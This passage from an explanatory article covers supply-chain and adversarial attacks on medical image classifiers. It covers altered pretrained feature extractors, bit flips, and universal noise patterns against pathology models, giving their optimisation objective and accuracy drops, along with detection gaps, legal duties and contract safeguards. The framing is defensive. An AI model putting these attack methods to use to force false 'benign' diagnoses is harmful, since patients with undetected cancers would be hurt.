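| Device manufacturer | an employee, an intruder, or the supplier of another pretrained part | the manufacturer, if it kept the publisher's file and a record of each later step |
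| Hospital server | an administrator, an intruder, or a hostile program on the same machine | the hospital, if it has the manufacturer's hash |
| Later update | anyone who controls the update system, or an extractor that goes into the update | the manufacturer before release; the hospital, if it compares the old and new versions |

A manufacturer may unknowingly sign a classifier built on an altered feature extractor, so a later check doesn't make up for a missing earlier one.

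The repository stage is the hardest to track because copies multiply. A user called csviverdeia has put a copy of Derm Foundation on Replicate, a site that runs models for its users. A developer who uses such a service sends an image and receives the output but never holds the weights, so they can't compare them with the original's. Another user offers fokan's *medsiglip-448-fp16-pruned20*, a version of MedSigLIP with 20% of the weights in its linear layers removed and the rest stored in 16 bits. MedSigLIP has about 800 million weights, most of them probably in linear layers, so this openly declared edit may have set some 160 million weights to zero. The copy's hash cannot match Google's, so a developer would do better to start from the original.

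A developer can also check the wrong file. In TensorFlow's SavedModel format, which that copy of Derm Foundation uses, saved_model.pb describes the calculation, and files in the "variables" folder hold the weights. On Hugging Face, roshanyadav's *dermatology_Model* and AbheetSethi's *Teledermatology_model* are skin models whose saved_model.pb files have the same hash, so they describe the same calculation, but their weights could still differ. Hugging Face's "Safe" file labels, such as those on the page for Stanford AIMI's chest X-ray model *XraySigLIP__vit-l-14__laion2b-s32b-b82k*, can't rule out altered weights either, because they come from scans for malicious code, which a file of altered weights does not contain.

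Manufacturers also have good reasons to replace an extractor after a product is in use. In Google's test on 79 skin conditions, a simple head on MedSigLIP's features scored 0.881, compared with 0.843 for Google's older specialised model. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random image with a condition above a random image without it. Such a replacement changes every weight in the extractor, so the manufacturer can't check the new version against the reference copy of the old one and has to establish the new version's origin from scratch.

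### Would anyone attack a clinic this way?

Every attack described so far was a research experiment, and none altered a classifier that was diagnosing patients. The experiments show what an attacker could do, but they are not evidence that anyone has attacked a classifier in clinical use. A real attack could go unrecognised, because a single wrong diagnosis looks like the mistakes an unaltered classifier makes.

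Altering weights is a roundabout method for an attacker who is already inside a hospital's network, because somebody who can write to the classifier's files can often write to its results too. Changing "malignant" to "benign" in a report takes no calculation or reference image, and it works even on a photograph the attacker has never seen. Flipping chosen bits in the server's memory is harder than altering the weight files. Unlike an edited report, a weight attack gives the same wrong answer to anyone who runs the image through the same system again, but few attackers would need that enough to justify the extra work.

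This objection is convincing for insiders, but it does not cover an attacker further up the supply chain, who cannot edit a hospital's reports but can still affect its diagnoses through the extractor. Ji and colleagues point out that an altered model may be nested inside another pretrained model, in which case the manufacturer may not know it is there.

Because the upstream attacker works at this distance, they must have the target image in advance. They must also guess which product will use the altered extractor and which hospital will use that product, then wait while the manufacturer builds, validates and sells it. If a patient arrives with a new mole, the photograph is taken too late for the attacker to use, and nobody has tested the skin attacks on a new photograph of a known lesion. An update could shorten the wait from years to days, but the attacker would still need the image beforehand.

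The attack is more plausible for stored images, for example when a hospital searches its archive for missed cancers, and for images that the attacker submits, such as an insurance applicant's photograph of a mole. An attacker could also distort a comparison between products by altering a model's diagnoses of a few public test images.

Spreading an altered model to many hospitals adds little to this kind of attack. The 2018 experiment targeted at most ten images per altered extractor, so a hundred hospitals using the same product would be at risk only if one of those images turned up. Someone who wanted to harm many patients would probably choose another method.

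### Changing the image instead

Some attacks on images don't require the patient's image in advance. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, computed a single faint noise pattern that disrupts models for microscope images of tissue. These models are feature extractors pretrained on tissue images. The researchers looked for a pattern δ that minimises the average over many images x of

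cos(f(x), f(x + δ)) = f(x) · f(x + δ) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(x + δ)‖),

where f is the extractor and every value in δ lies between −ε and ε. The cosine is 1 when the original and disturbed images have features in the same proportions, and it falls as the features diverge. The researchers set ε to 20, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which would allow changes of up to 8% of the full range.

The pattern was computed on one model, UNI2-h, and added to images of colorectal tissue that were not used to compute it. The accuracy of a classifier built on UNI2-h fell from 97.37% to 12.27%, about what guessing among nine tissue types would give. The same pattern lowered the accuracy of Virchow2, whose weights the simulated attacker did not use, from 97.23% to 25.52%, and that of Prov-Gigapath from 96.42% to 48.69%.

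They also computed patterns for single images and for single tissue types. The table gives the accuracy of the UNI2-h classifier after each attack.

| Noise pattern made for | What the attacker must know about the patient | Accuracy on the images used to make it | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| one image | an exact digital copy of the image | 0.00% | 95.00% |
| one tissue type | the type of tissue | 1.42% | 29.80% |
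| all images | nothing | 14.10% | 12.27% |

To make a noise pattern for one image, an attacker needs a copy of that image in advance, as in a weight attack on one target image. An attacker who has that copy, knows the model and can alter the image before it reaches the classifier has little reason to change the weights. The universal pattern doesn't require a copy, but someone still has to add the noise to each image between the microscope's scanner and the model. An intruder at the hospital could therefore use it, but an attacker who can reach only the extractor could not.

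The universal pattern also gives the attacker less control. It tends to spread the model's wrong answers over several tissue types, whereas the 2018 weight attack, at its best settings, almost always produced the chosen diagnosis. This matters less when there are only two possible diagnoses, because any error is then the one the attacker wants.

These figures are for small patches of tissue. Wang and colleagues also attacked SlideChat, a model that answers questions about whole slides, with a noise pattern computed for its own image extractor. SlideChat's accuracy across all the diagnostic tasks fell only from 54.2% to 49.1%, but its accuracy at predicting whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors fell from 79.3% to 60.6%. The noise may also be more visible than the paper's general description suggests. Wang and colleagues call the disturbed colorectal images almost indistinguishable from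 the originals, but write that the pattern caused "clear visual perturbations" in a separate collection of tumour images.

Blurring the images before classification largely cancelled the original noise pattern, but it also removed fine detail that pathologists need. A new pattern computed to account for the blurring got past this defence. A digital signature added at the scanner would be a better defence, because any later change to the image would invalidate it. The signature would not reveal a weight attack, which leaves the image unchanged, and a hash of the weights would not reveal noise in the image. A clinic that wants protection from both attacks therefore has to check the image signature and the hash of the weights.

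### When a doctor would catch the error

The harm from a forced misdiagnosis depends on what the clinic does next. If the classifier labels a harmless mole malignant, a doctor will usually do a biopsy, removing tissue for a pathologist to examine. The patient goes through a worrying and unnecessary procedure, but the pathologist will probably correct the diagnosis. A false "benign" is more dangerous because it makes the doctor less likely to order the biopsy that would reveal the mistake.

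A dermatologist who examines the lesion before seeing the classifier's answer has an independent chance of catching a false "benign". That protection weakens if the dermatologist sees the answer first and relies heavily on it. It disappears if the classifier decides which patients see a dermatologist, or if a patient uses it at home and accepts "benign" without consulting a doctor.

Random spot checks are unlikely to catch this attack. If a dermatologist re-reads 5% of the images that the classifier labelled benign, the one attacked image has a 5% chance of being among them. Spot checks are good at finding a classifier that misses many melanomas, but this attack causes only one miss. Asking patients with doubtful lesions to return after some weeks is more promising, because the clinic then takes a new photograph, which may not trigger the planted error. The doctor can also see whether the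 lesion has changed. However, if the lesion is a melanoma, the wait delays treatment.

A biopsy is an independent check only if a person reads it. If a pathology model sorts the slides and the pathologist looks only at the ones it flags, a false "benign" can end the investigation at this later stage. But the tissue remains, so the laboratory can rescan it or examine it under a microscope if someone doubts the result.

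### Legal duties in the European Union and the United States

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the manufacturer's technical measures must prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data, attacks on pretrained components used in training, and inputs designed to cause errors. The 2017 and 2018 attacks altered a pretrained component of this kind. Bit flips in a running classifier fit the general duty to resist tampering better than they fit this list. Article 15 does not prescribe signatures, hashes or any other particular measure, and "where appropriate" lets the manufacturer argue that a measure was unnecessary.

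Most AI medical devices count as high-risk because an outside body has to assess them before sale, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. A few low-risk devices that manufacturers may certify themselves can fall outside the category. But Article 15 does not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and moved the start date for these devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

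Products already on the market by then are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. The law firm Cuatrecasas points out in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that one lawfully sold unit exempts later units of the same type and model. A skin classifier that first went on sale in July 2028 could therefore be sold for years without meeting Article 15, as long as its design stayed the same. Replacing its extractor might well count as a significant change, though the amendment does not settle this. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and this deadline may cover systems for some public hospitals.

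The duty may also become narrower before it takes effect. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where manufacturers may follow device law instead of particular AI Act requirements, including those in Article 15, if the protection is at least equivalent. According to Taylor Wessing, a separate Commission proposal of December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to consider information security when they develop software and to specify protection against unauthorised access, but it does not specifically address pretrained weights.

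Article 25 of the AI Act also requires the manufacturer of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component to agree in writing on the information and assistance that the manufacturer needs to comply. The European Union's amendment allows fines for breaches of this duty. The duty does not cover most components published under a free and open-source licence. Google's terms restrict how developers may use its medical models, so it is doubtful that those terms count as such a licence.

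In the United States, the binding rules cover cybersecurity in general. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to new submissions for medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Manufacturers must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities after sale and maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security. They must also provide a software bill of materials listing the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components. The statute does not mention model weights, so a manufacturer could list the software library that runs a classifier but omit the extractor that determines its diagnoses.

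The FDA's guidance on cybersecurity in medical devices, reissued in June 2025, recommends ways to meet these duties but does not itself bind manufacturers. In January 2025 the agency also published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, which discusses AI-specific threats such as data poisoning. A draft carries even less weight than final guidance, and this one would still be a recommendation if finalized. Manufacturers should check whether the FDA has replaced either document.

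### What a buyer can ask for

A hospital's purchase contract can set stricter conditions than the law does. It can start by requiring a record of where each pretrained part came from. For a product built on Derm Foundation, the manufacturer should be able to give the version number (the model card lists 1.0.0), the download page and date, and the hash of every weight file, not just saved_model.pb. The record should also list any conversion or removal of weights and state whether the manufacturer froze the extractor. If the manufacturer fine-tuned the whole network instead, the contract should require it to keep the extractor file from before fine-tuning.

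The hospital can also ask the manufacturer to sign the program and weights in each release, and to have the product check the signature at installation and whenever it loads the model. If the product sends images to a remote service, the hospital cannot make this check and has to rely on the service's operator. The contract should then specify who may change the model and how the hospital will find out about changes.

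Updates deserve the most attention because they can bring new weights into a clinic quickly. A hospital can require approval before any update installs, and can run the old and new versions on its stored images before switching. This comparison is particularly useful because an attack on a known image is most plausible when that image is already in storage. At the 2017 preprint's disagreement rate of about 3.3%, an archive of 10,000 images would produce about 330 changed diagnoses, and a dermatologist could start with those that went from malignant to benign. If the archive contained a target image and the old version had not been tampered with, that image would be among the changed diagnoses.

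Keeping a reference copy of the approved classifier makes it possible to investigate a suspicious diagnosis later. If the running classifier labels an image benign and the reference copy labels the identical image malignant, the model has changed. If both produce the same wrong label, the cause may be an altered image, an ordinary error, or an alteration that was already present when the hospital received the product. Only the publisher's original extractor can help investigate that last possibility. Google's terms complicate long-term storage, because a developer has to delete all copies if Google terminates the agreement. The hospital and the manufacturer should record the hashes separately, since a hash is not a copy of the model.

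These measures all depend on logs. For each diagnosis, the system should record the time, the hash of the model in memory, the probabilities it gave and the exact image file it received. A compressed or resized copy may not be enough, because an error planted for one image file may not appear when an investigator tests a different version. The contract should also require the manufacturer to tell its customers promptly when it finds altered weights anywhere in its supply chain, so that each hospital can use its logs to identify the patients whose images the affected version classified.
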